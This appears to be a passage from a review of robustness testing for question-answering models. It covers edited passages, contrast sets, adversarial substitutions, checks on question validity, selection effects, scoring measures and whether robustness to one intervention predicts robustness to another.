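|---|---|
| Modal negation | Ada Finch *couldn't design* a bridge for Harlow in 1902. |
| Adverbial modification | Ada Finch *almost designed* a bridge for Harlow in 1902. |
| Implicit negation | Ada Finch *was prevented from designing* a bridge for Harlow in 1902. |
| Explicit negation | Ada Finch *didn't succeed in designing* a bridge for Harlow in 1902. |
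| Polarity reversing | Ada Finch *lacked the nerve to design* a bridge for Harlow in 1902. |
| Negated polarity preserving | Ada Finch *wouldn't find the opportunity to design* a bridge for Harlow in 1902. |

"Polarity" here means whether the sentence implies that the action took place. "Lacked the nerve to" implies that it didn't happen, without using a word like "not". "Found the opportunity to" implies that it happened, and the negation reverses this.

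Schlegel and colleagues inserted such expressions into reports of invented football matches, which they generated from templates with a program. The program records the events in each match, so it can work out the correct answer before and after a change. With real passages, they would have had to check the effect on every answer by hand. The program produced 4,200 groups of passages, with one to three modifications in each altered passage.

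A model trained on Wikipedia paragraphs might fail on these reports simply because they are unfamiliar. To allow for this, each group includes a *control*, a version of the passage without the sentence that the program modified. In the Harlow example, the control contains only the sentence about Tom Reyes, who is therefore the correct answer. If a model finds Finch in the original and Reyes in the control, it can evidently handle this kind of question and passage. If it then returns Finch when she only "almost" designed a bridge, the word "almost" is probably the problem. The researchers score models accordingly:

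DICE = questions correct in all three versions / questions correct in the original and the control

DICE stands for "domain-independent consistency evaluation". If a model answers 50 questions correctly in both the original and control versions, and also answers 10 of those correctly in the modified version, its DICE score is 10/50, or 20%.

The researchers trained twelve models, from BiDAF to large versions of T5 and ALBERT (another successor to BERT), on each of four datasets. The average DICE score was 19%, compared with 5% for random guessing among names and numbers. The highest was 40%, for an ALBERT model trained on DROP. People scored 87% on a sample of 100 modified passages. A BERT model trained on similar generated passages scored 98%, so models of this type can learn the task.

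"Almost" and similar adverbs were the hardest category, with an average score of 14%, and explicit negation was the easiest, at 26%. Larger models did better. From the smallest ALBERT model to the largest, the DICE score rose by 93%, while average exact match on the usual datasets rose by only 15%.

When a model answered the original and the control correctly but failed on the modified version, it gave the original answer 82% of the time. This pattern is undersensitivity. If the unfamiliar expressions had only confused the models, their wrong answers would probably have varied more.

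The training data may explain why models ignored these expressions. Adverbs like "almost" appeared in 5% to 22% of the training passages, depending on the dataset, but among 647 questions whose answers stood close to such an adverb, the researchers found only one in which it changed the answer. In 4% of the cases, even the dataset's reference answer ignored the adverb. A model could therefore do well in training while ignoring such words.

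### Edits written by experts

Templates give the tester full control but limit what a passage can describe. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit real test questions by hand. The experts could change the passage or the question to create a *contrast set*, a group of slightly altered versions of one test question, usually with a different correct answer.

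One passage describes Tom as an alcoholic, and the question is how often he drinks. "Every other night" is a likely answer. An expert changed the passage to give Tom very healthy habits, which makes that answer unlikely.

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested one of the best models of the time. The last column of the table gives their measure of *consistency*, the percentage of sets in which the model answered the original and every edited version correctly. The other scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, accuracy for BoolQ, and exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO.

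| Dataset | What the questions require | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Arithmetic, counting and sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a word refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes or no | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| ROPES | Applying a described effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

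The experts did not select edits for making a model fail, so such selection can't explain these losses. The edited questions may have been somewhat harder than the originals, though. Members of the team who had not written the edits tried at least 100 questions from two of these datasets. Their scores fell by 3.0 points on ROPES, far less than the model's 15.2, but by 6.8 on Quoref, almost half the model's 15.1.

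Consistency scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, because the sets vary in size. ROPES has one edited version for each original, and BoolQ has about five. If the BoolQ model's mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got about 17% of the sets entirely right. It got 59% entirely right, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain sets.

The DROP edits include a version of the reordering test. Many questions about wars ask which of two events came first, and the question writers tended to follow the order of the passage. To counter this, the experts changed the order of the events in the question or in the passage, or swapped their dates. The model, MTMSN, scored 47.3 on these edits and 67.5 on questions to which the experts had added a reasoning step. The lower score covers all three changes, so it doesn't show whether the order of the text or the new dates lowered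 it.

### Changing the question instead

A tester can also create a mismatch by changing the question instead of the passage. If the passage describes only the Harlow bridge, a system asked who designed the Barlow bridge should reply that there is no answer. Welbl and colleagues automated this test with a search that replaces names in the question with others of the same type. In another version, the search replaces words with others of the same part of speech.

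The adversarial search counts a replacement as a success only if the model returns its old answer with a higher probability than before. If no single replacement works, the program keeps the five most promising questions and changes them again, up to a fixed number of times. The model was a BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, so it could predict that a question had no answer.

After up to six rounds, replacing names succeeded for 54.7% of the questions that the model had tried to answer. Replacing other words succeeded for as many as 95%, but many of the resulting questions made no sense (one was "Who built the monks?") and others still had the same answer. When the researchers inspected successful cases, 84% of the name replacements were valid, compared with 51% of the others. If those shares hold for all the successes, each method produced a valid question for a little under half of the questions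 the model had tried to answer.

Even a small search, with one round and 32 candidate names, succeeded for 34% of the questions. On average, the model had assigned a lower probability to its original answer on the vulnerable questions (72.9%) than on the rest (83.8%).

RoBERTa was less vulnerable to name replacements, at 34.5%. But on the questions where the program succeeded against RoBERTa, it also succeeded against BERT 90.7% of the time. The two models therefore largely share this weakness.

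### Passing one test by failing the other

Edits that keep the answer test for oversensitivity, and edits that change it test for undersensitivity. Gardner and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets. An adversarial example changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

The fault that makes a system fail one of these tests can make it pass the other. For example, a system could answer the question about Harlow's first bridge with either of two crude rules. The first rule returns the first person named in the passage. The second looks for "designed" and returns the name directly before it, or moves on to the next sentence if no name is there. The second sentence of the passage, about Tom Reyes, stays the same in every version.

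| First sentence | Correct answer | First person named | Name directly before "designed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Finch designed a bridge for Harlow in 1902. | Ada Finch | Ada Finch | Ada Finch |
| Ada Finch drew the plans for a bridge for Harlow in 1902. | Ada Finch | Ada Finch | **Tom Reyes** |
| Ada Finch almost designed a bridge for Harlow in 1902. | Tom Reyes | **Ada Finch** | Tom Reyes |

The answers in bold are wrong. Wording doesn't affect the rule that returns the first person named, so it passes the paraphrase test but misses "almost". The rule that looks for "designed" handles "almost" correctly, but only because any interruption makes it skip to Tom Reyes, which is also why it fails on the paraphrase.

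The encoder-only models in these studies behaved more like the rule that returns the first person named. With Wikipedia edits, RoBERTa-large lost only 0.29% of its F1 on SQuAD 1.1. When Schlegel and colleagues trained the same type of model on SQuAD, its DICE score was 16%. The comparison is rough because the passages and training runs were different, but some of the stability under harmless edits may come from the same insensitivity to small changes that causes a model to miss "almost".

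Correcting one fault can make the other worse. When Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on randomly altered questions, its exact match rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable questions but fell from 70.1 to 66.1 on answerable ones, because the model had become more likely to give no answer.

A tester can catch both faults by pairing each question with the original passage, a paraphrase, and an edit that changes the answer, and giving credit only if the system answers correctly from all three. A system following either crude rule would get no credit on the Harlow question. DICE already combines several versions, but none is a paraphrase, so a system could score well even if it changed its answer whenever the wording changed.

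Newer models may be less likely to keep an old answer. In MemoReason, the test by Tighidet and colleagues that replaced names, dates and numbers, models repeated the original answer in at most 3.2% of their failures on reasoning questions, compared with the 82% that Schlegel and colleagues found. But MemoReason removes the original names and figures from the passage, so a model can usually repeat an old answer only from memory. Edits of the kind Schlegel and colleagues used, as in "Ada Finch almost designed a bridge", leave the old answer in the passage, so a model that overlooks "almost" can copy it.

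## Checking the modified passages and scoring the answers

A tester has to check the modified passages before blaming a lower score on the system's reading. The scoring program only compares each reply with a recorded answer, so even a careful reader loses marks if an edit has made that answer wrong.

### Four checks

The tester checks whether the passage is readable, whether the question has exactly one right answer, whether that answer matches the recorded one, and whether people still find it. In the examples below, the question is "Who designed the Harlow bridge?" and the recorded answer is Ada Finch.

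| Check | A version that fails it | A careful reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the passage readable? | The Harlow bridge Ada was Reyes by designed Finch Tom in 1902. | None |
| Is there exactly one right answer? | Ada Finch designed the first Harlow bridge and Leo Marsh the second. | Either name, or both |
| Is it the recorded answer? | The town rejected Ada Finch's plan for the Harlow bridge and built Leo Marsh's. | Leo Marsh |
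| Do people still find it? | Of the designs by Leo Marsh, Ada Finch and Mia Stone for the Harlow bridge, the town rejected the first and last and built the other. | Ada Finch, but many people would slip |

The fourth version is fair, since the text supports the recorded answer. But if people fail on it as often as a system does, the failure reveals little about the system.

A program can do part of the first check. *perturber* (2026) describes software that applies 68 kinds of change to a text and measures how well each one preserves the meaning. Those measurements revealed two defects in the software, which a tester might otherwise have mistaken for weaknesses in a model.

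The second and third checks should start with the unedited questions. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several language models 250 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP. They then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They discarded between 41 and 86 questions per dataset and corrected the recorded answer to another four to six. Many questions were so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. Others made little sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Such faults accounted for 77% to 91% of the models' errors on the original samples.

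A question that was already faulty doesn't always distort a robustness test, because a system may fail on it both before and after the edit. Open-ended questions cause more trouble. If the dataset lists only one of three acceptable answers and an edit makes the system switch from that answer to another acceptable one, the switch counts as a failure.

### The Wikipedia edits as a worked case

Wu and colleagues, who replaced passages with later versions from Wikipedia, carried out the fourth check. They used 210 edited passages from SQuAD 2.0 on which at least one encoder-only model had gone from right to wrong. Two people marked the shortest span that answered the question, or left the answer blank, and a third settled disagreements. By this method, 86% of the cases were valid. In the other 14%, about 29 cases, people did not find the recorded answer. The first two people agreed well, with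 a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The annotators saw only the edited passages, so some of those 29 questions may have been just as hard before the edit. When Longpre and colleagues tested people on substituted names, those people missed the intended answer in 9% of the *unaltered* passages.

An edit can cast doubt on the recorded answer, as one of the failures in the study shows. The original passage said that Jacksonville suffered from urban sprawl after World War II. The question asked what the city suffered from after World War I, so it was recorded as unanswerable. A vandal then changed the number of the war in the passage, and two models switched their answer to "rapid urban sprawl". It is no longer clear that they were wrong.

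It is unclear how much of GPT-4o's loss such faults could explain. On the challenge set from SQuAD 1.1, its score fell by 7.3 points, from 218 correct answers out of 234 to 201, but the human check did not cover this set. Wu and colleagues built it from a different version of SQuAD with a slightly different definition of failure. In their appendices, they describe the search for questions in detail but report no separate validation by people.

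If 14% of these 234 questions were also faulty, that would be about 33, almost twice the net loss of 17. Faults could then explain the entire fall if GPT-4o went from right to wrong on about half of the faulty questions. But if its losses were no more common on faulty questions than on sound ones, faults would account for only two or three of the 17, or about one point.

The true share of faulty questions may be lower than 14%, because SQuAD 1.1 has no deliberately unanswerable questions, which Vendrow and colleagues found were often ambiguous. GPT-4o answered 33 questions incorrectly on the edited passages (the match with the estimate above is a coincidence). A few people could check these questions directly in an afternoon by answering them from both the original and the edited passages.

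The uncertainty matters even more for the full SQuAD 1.1 test, where no encoder-only model lost more than 1% of its score. One broken question in a hundred would be enough to cause a drop that large.

DROP has a further problem with the third check, because a recorded number can go out of date and still appear elsewhere in the passage, like the 29 lamps on the Harlow bridge. Edits do change figures, and the taxonomy Wu and colleagues used for the SQuAD edits has a category for updated numbers, dates and scores. Some recorded DROP answers could well be wrong after the edit, and the study reports no human check that would show how many.

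Wrong records probably don't explain the whole average loss of 22% on DROP, though. They should hurt a model most when it calculates correctly, because it then gives the new answer and is marked wrong. The two largest models in that test, Falcon3-10B and Qwen2.5-14B, lost only 13% and 15%. Unless these models gained marks elsewhere, wrong records lowered their scores by no more than those amounts.

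### Choosing questions because a model failed

Valid questions can still give a misleading average if the tester selected them for their results. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, whether it reads the original passage or the edited one, so the edits have no effect. In one run, it answers 800 questions correctly from the original passages but, by chance, misses 160 of those on the edited ones. The tester keeps these 160 as a challenge set.

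| | Original passages | Edited passages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, all 1,000 questions | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| First run, the 160 selected questions | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Second run, the same 160 questions | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

On the second run, the score on the *original* passages falls by 20 points although nothing has changed. The tester had selected questions on which the model was lucky the first time, and a model often isn't as lucky again. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

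This effect also occurs in real measurements. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models improve themselves, selected problems that a model solved in roughly 25% to 75% of eight attempts. The average solve rate was 52.2% at selection and 55.2% when the same problems were measured again with 128 attempts. The researchers used the second measurement as their baseline so that luck in the first would not look like a change in the model. Selecting models has the same effect as selecting questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score favours lucky ones even when each takes an unseen test only once, so the system that looks most robust out of twenty has probably been a little lucky.

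Encoder-only models usually give the same answer each time they are run on the same passage, so a second run would not show how much chance affected the results. Chance enters during training, for instance through the random order of the data. A retrained copy would probably fail on a somewhat different set of questions.

The figures that Wu and colleagues give for the full test and for the challenge set show how large the difference can be. These are relative changes after the edits on SQuAD 1.1, in F1 for the first three models and in inclusion match for the last two:

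| Model | All matched passages | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.6% | −32.4% |
| DeBERTa-large | −0.5% | −15.2% |
| Flan-T5-XL | −1.0% | −11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |

The questions were selected partly using results from DistilBERT and DeBERTa-large, so chance errors by those two models inflate their losses. The other three models, which were not used in the selection, lost more on the challenge set because it contains a much higher share of damaging edits, and probably of faulty ones too.

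For each pair of passages, the search also chose which version to treat as the original, picking the direction that produced more failures. The original had to be in SQuAD, which limited the choice. Where both directions were possible, a pair on which edits had helped the models could enter the set as a pair on which edits had hurt them.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets, using one model at a time. They trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from that model's internal representation of each question, removed the questions that most classifiers got right, and tested 18 models on the rest. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering.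 After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

The ranking of the 18 models depended on which model was used to filter the questions. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being ranked, that model dropped several places, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, and none rose. The questions left after filtering were also those on which human annotators agreed least. A set of failures is therefore likely to contain more ambiguous questions than the dataset it came from, and the share of invalid cases among all the edited questions is probably lower than the 14% found among the Wikipedia failures.

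Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in questions that people wrote to defeat a particular model, including the AdversarialQA reading questions aimed at BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They had too few such datasets to draw a firm conclusion.

### What the scores count

Even with sound questions and no selection, the same set of answers can produce very different numbers. For example, a system might get 90 of 100 questions right before an intervention and 88 after it, with six answers changing from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

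| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 90 − 88 | 2 points |
| Relative drop | 2 / 90 | 2.2% |
| Prediction flips | (6 + 4) / 100 | 10% |
| Consistency (right both times) | 84 / 100 | 84% |
| Right answers that survived | 84 / 90 | 93.3% |

A second system with two losses and no gains would have the same absolute and relative drops, but only two flips and a consistency of 88%. Someone who needs the same question to get the same answer next week should prefer the second system, but couldn't identify it from the drop alone.

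The published totals for GPT-4o don't separate gains from losses. Its net loss of 17 questions could consist of 17 losses and no gains, or of as many as 33 losses and 16 gains. Gains do occur with Wikipedia edits. Wu and colleagues collected 85 passages on which at least two encoder-only models failed before the edit and succeeded after it.

The marking rule also affects the result. In the invented test, two of the six losses might be replies of "Ada Finch in 1902". These fail exact match but pass *inclusion match*, which accepts any reply containing a reference answer. With inclusion match, the score after the intervention would be 90 and the drop would disappear, but eight flips would remain. Inclusion match suits chatbots, which tend to reply in full sentences, but it also accepts the wrong answer "It was Tom Reyes, not Ada Finch" when the reference is "Ada Finch". For unanswerable questions,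 Wu and colleagues searched the replies for a list of phrases such as "it is not possible", so a refusal worded differently could count as a wrong answer.

Relative drop causes trouble when a tester calculates it for each question and then takes the average. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, give the example of a question answered several times in different versions. A fall from 80% to 10% is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 10% to 80% is a drop of *minus* 700%, so one improvement cancels out eight equally large losses. If the original score was 0, the measure is undefined for any improvement, and testers usually leave such questions out. They suggest a symmetric measure, Cohen's *h*, here divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1:

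h = (2/π) × (arcsin √p_after − arcsin √p_before)

The fall from 80% to 10% now gives −0.5 and the rise gives +0.5. The average of these values shows whether the intervention hurts overall, and the average of their absolute values shows how much the answers moved. When Ackerman and colleagues added a random passage to BoolQ questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy fell from 89% to 88%. The signed average was −0.01 and the absolute average was 0.05, so most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

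Published flip rates can also be hard to interpret, because some include any changed answer, even a change from one wrong answer to another. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) uses this broader definition. Two of the models it tested each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of prompt change, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8.

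### Flips that happen anyway

Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If the chance of a correct answer is *p*, exactly one of two independent attempts will be correct with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This could account for everything in the invented test. If the system always gets 80 of the questions right and has an even chance on the other 20, it will average 90 correct answers. Two runs on *unchanged* passages will differ on 10 questions on average, typically with about five losses and five gains. Six losses and four gains would be as unremarkable as six heads in ten coin tosses. A system with a 90% chance on every question would have the same average score but about 18 flips. The tester therefore can't work out the normal number of flips from accuracy, and has to run the original passages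 more than once and count them.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did this on a large scale for irrelevant context. They took up to 500 exam and factual questions from each of four datasets and placed about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before each question. The questions have no passage, so this does not test reading, but the added text contains neither a clue nor a competing answer. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten pseudo-word strings.

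For each question, the researchers compared the share of correct answers with and without the added text. A model that was right in 18 of 20 attempts without it and 12 of 20 with it drops by 30 percentage points. *Instability* is the average size of this change, whatever its direction. To estimate how much instability sampling alone would produce, they drew groups of answers at random from the attempts without added text, treated some of them as if they came from attempts with it, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

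| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Observed instability | Expected from sampling alone | Instability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |

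DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of almost five points more than sampling can explain. For GPT-5.5, nearly half of the observed instability would have appeared without any added text. Sampling accounts for an even larger share for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, at 5.3 of the 6.6 points. The pseudo-words sometimes improved accuracy, as they did for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 8.5 points on GPQA.

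The researchers also measured the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses. Choosing questions this way brings back the selection problem, so in one analysis they used half of the attempts to find those questions and the other half to measure the loss. This lowered the estimated loss on MMLU-Pro from 20.6 to 12.0 points for GPT-5.5, but only from 56.5 to 51.8 for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's loss is therefore mostly real and concentrated in a small part of the test.

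Writing out its steps before answering reduced GPT-4.1's corrected instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points but did not eliminate it.

Different models changed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split each model's attempts in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. So meaningless text affects each model in a repeatable way that doesn't carry over to other models, whereas Jia and Liang's misleading sentences tended to fool several models at once.

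Within one model, different kinds of irrelevant text affected partly the same questions. The researchers compared the effects of pseudo-words on GPT-5.4 with those of random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions and answers. The average correlation between the changes was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes caused by 10 tokens of pseudo-words and by 10,000 was only 0.08, so lengthening the same kind of text can cause failures on different questions.

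## Does robustness to one intervention predict robustness to another?

Answering this question requires testing the same systems with several interventions. Few reading-comprehension studies do this and report results for each system. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* does both, and its scores show whether the models that resisted one attack also resisted the others.

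### Four attacks on four models

AdvRACE, the benchmark from that study, consists of four altered copies of the RACE test set, each with 4,934 multiple-choice questions.

- **Inserted sentences.** A program replaces the nouns in the question with near neighbours and one other word with its opposite, then completes the result with one of the question's own wrong options. One question asks what Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do. The new sentence has Zimmerman trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison from building an art centre. The program puts two such sentences at random places in the passage.
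- **Character swaps.** The program swaps two adjacent letters inside important words, so that "area" becomes "aera". This affects about 7% of the words.
- **Extracted options.** Phrases from the passage that a separate model rates as likely answers replace the three wrong options.
- **Generated options.** A language model reads the passage and the question and writes three new wrong options.

The changes to the options leave the passage intact. Unlike Jia and Liang's AddSent, none of the attacks selects the change that most reduces the tested model's performance.

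The researchers also tried two attacks that they left out of the benchmark. In the first, they searched for word substitutions that made RoBERTa fail, then tested the other models on the same altered text. The substitutions harmed those models' performance much less than RoBERTa's. In the second, they paraphrased the passages, which harmed every model's performance by a similar amount but made too many questions unanswerable.

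The table gives relative drops. The drops for word replacement and paraphrase were calculated from the accuracies in the study's appendix. XLNet is a pretrained model of the same generation as RoBERTa.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Inserted sentences | Character swaps | Extracted options | Generated options | Word replacement | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5 | 62.8% | 28.8% | 52.0% | 17.8% | 6.3% | 13.3% |
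| XLNet | 79.9 | 32.3% | 20.7% | 44.9% | 19.0% | 6.5% | 14.6% |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 25.6% | 17.1% | 41.7% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 13.6% |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 19.5% | 15.1% | 39.5% | 17.6% | 6.4% | 14.3% |

Professional annotators answered 50 questions from each of the benchmark's four test sets. They judged 98% to 100% of the questions answerable and got 90% to 96% right, whereas they answered all 50 of the original questions correctly. The researchers attribute the errors to ordinary misreadings. That may not explain all the errors on the test set with inserted sentences, where the human score was lowest, but the models' scores fell by an average of 35%, far more than the annotators' scores did.

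Under word replacement, BERT, XLNet and ALBERT each lost between 6.3% and 6.5% of their scores, so a tester who had tried only this attack would have called them equally robust. But when sentences were inserted, BERT lost a share of its score more than three times as large as ALBERT's. The evidence is limited because the search targeted RoBERTa, and a search aimed at each model might have found differences between them. The study also reports no human check of the replaced words.

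The paraphrase column varies just as little across models, but this may be because some paraphrased passages no longer contain the information needed to answer the question. A strong model is then at nearly the same disadvantage as a weak one.

### What four models can show

Across the four models, the published drops from inserted sentences have a correlation of about 0.99 with the drops from character swaps and about 0.02 with the drops from generated options. Taken literally, these figures mean that a model's resistance to misleading sentences almost perfectly predicts its resistance to misspellings but does not predict its resistance to new wrong options.

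The low correlation depends on a single model, since leaving out BERT raises it from 0.02 to 0.91. The drops from generated options also differ by only 1.4 percentage points between the most and least affected models. An accuracy near 70% on 4,934 questions is uncertain by about 1.3 points either way, so much of this variation could be chance.

Four models are too few to estimate any correlation reliably. If two attacks had unrelated, normally distributed effects, a sample of four models would be equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1. One such pair in ten would show a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9.

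A correlation of 0.99 is harder to put down to chance, but clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on the original test, could also explain it. Clean accuracy has a correlation of about −0.998 with both the drop from inserted sentences and the drop from character swaps, so more accurate models tended to lose less under either attack. Two attacks can therefore appear to expose the same weakness only because better models do better at both.

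Adjusting for clean accuracy can't separate robustness from general ability here. Removing the part of each drop that clean accuracy predicts changes the correlation from 0.99 to about −0.93, but the remaining differences are less than two percentage points per model, too small to show that resisting one attack makes a model worse at resisting the other. Separating robustness from ability would have required models with the same clean accuracy but different losses under at least one attack. The models would also have had to differ less in their pretraining, which could affect clean accuracy and both kinds of robustness.

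### Similar clean scores, different word swaps

A smaller study, *Are you tough enough?* (Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek, 2018), compared three older systems with nearly equal clean accuracy (exact-match scores of 68% or 69% on SQuAD). The researchers took only questions that the systems had answered correctly and used a program to find the word in the question that most influenced each answer. They then replaced that word with a synonym, its nearest neighbour in an embedding space, or a random word. The table gives the percentage of questions that still received the same answer.

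| System | Synonym | Nearest neighbour | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | 64 | 69 | 43 |
| BiDAF | 65 | 70 | 48 |
| QANet | 70 | 72 | 51 |

The ranking is the same in every column, although each kind of swap had only 500 questions, so gaps of one or two points mean little. At first sight, the consistent ranking suggests a general robustness that does not show up in clean scores.

But keeping the same answer is not desirable in every column. A system should keep its answer when a synonym replaces a question word, but a random word usually makes the question meaningless. The researchers estimate that 37% of the nearest-neighbour swaps also changed the meaning severely, often by introducing an opposite. QANet kept its answer most often in all three tests, whether or not it should have. The tests may therefore agree because they all measure how little a system's answer depends on one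 word of the question. Since every test replaces a question word, the results cannot show whether QANet would also handle distractors best.

### Characters, words and paraphrases

Tests at different levels of the text tend to agree on which change is worst. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, altered the passages in three ways. They replaced 25% of the characters with symbols that look identical to a person, replaced 25% of the words with near neighbours, or paraphrased whole sentences. They never changed the answer itself, and they left any sentence that contained it out of the paraphrasing. These are the numbers of errors by models that had trained on ordinary passages:

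| Passage | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, SQuAD | BERT, SQuAD | BERT, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,732 | 1,732 | 6,089 |
| Characters replaced | 7,879 | 4,028 | 7,608 |
| Words replaced | 5,039 | 2,981 | 6,575 |
| Sentences paraphrased | 3,737 | 1,766 | 6,120 |

Character changes did the most damage and paraphrases the least in every column. On SQuAD, BERT made fewer errors than BiDAF under each change, so all three tests expose "the same weakness" if that means ranking these two models in the same order.

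On SQuAD, BERT was much more robust than BiDAF to replaced characters but only slightly more robust to replaced words. Replacing characters caused 2,296 additional errors for BERT and 4,147 for BiDAF, while replacing words caused 1,249 and 1,307.

The three changes also differed in strength, which a comparison of error counts does not show. Two annotators examined a sample of 100 altered passages. They could not tell the character changes from the original text, although these changes misled the models most. The original meaning survived in only 65% of the cases with replaced words and 83% of those with paraphrases, so some of the errors after word replacement could be due to changes in meaning.

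The near-zero effect of paraphrasing depended on how the researchers did it. In a second experiment, on 1,000 SQuAD questions, they identified the five words in the passage that most affected the model's prediction and forced the paraphrasing program to avoid them. F1 then fell moderately, from 89.96 to 84.55.

Part of the difference may come from lost evidence. In the researchers' example, the question is who led the Broncos with 105 receptions. The original passage gives that number for Demaryius Thomas, but the targeted paraphrase leaves it out, and the model switches to another player. The model's error is therefore hard to call a failure to recognise a paraphrase.

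### The case for one common factor

Despite these differences, models that are more accurate on standard tests usually do better on altered ones too. Awadalla and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, evaluated more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets. In many cases, a model's accuracy on questions like those in its training data was enough to determine its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. This suggests that general question-answering ability could explain much of what testers call robustness, although a new dataset changes many things at once, unlike a controlled intervention.

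Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue for a common factor more directly. They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. One of the six was the reading dataset BoolQ. Each example appeared in 24 configurations, which combined:

- two wordings of the prompt
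- two or four worked examples
- ordinary spacing, altered spacing or random strings around the prompt
- two settings for the randomness of the model's output

A model counted as consistent on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On the IMDB film reviews, the models' accuracy was 95% to 97% and their consistency was 81% to 94%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently across configurations, it would answer correctly in all 24 for 48% of examples (0.97²⁴). The models' errors must therefore have been concentrated on particular examples.

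The researchers conclude that robustness appears once a model has mastered a task, and that measuring it separately may deserve less emphasis. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a model always answers 88 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and answers the other 12 at random. It will be right about 94 times in each configuration but consistent on about 88 questions, since 24 random answers to the same question almost never all agree. Small changes to the prompt affect only the random answers, so the model becomes more consistent as it masters more questions.

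However, most of the variance in this study could come from differences between the datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on the science questions to 97% on IMDB. A strong relation across such a range shows that models answer easy tasks more consistently, but not that two models with equal accuracy on one task are equally robust. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

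The relation between accuracy and robustness can change direction, depending on the level of accuracy and the measure. Ackerman and colleagues report clean accuracy and the average size of the change in score, whether up or down, for seven models. On BoolQ, where clean accuracy was between 81% and 97%, the correlation between the two is about −0.91, so the more accurate models changed less. On PopQA, a set of factual questions without passages, clean accuracy was only 13% to 39% and the correlation is about 0.99, so the more accurate models changed more. A model that nearly always fails has few correct answers to lose, so its score looks stable.

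A similar effect appears in figures that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. On its financial questions, the least accurate of 14 models scored 4% but had the highest robustness score, because consistent failure also raises that score.

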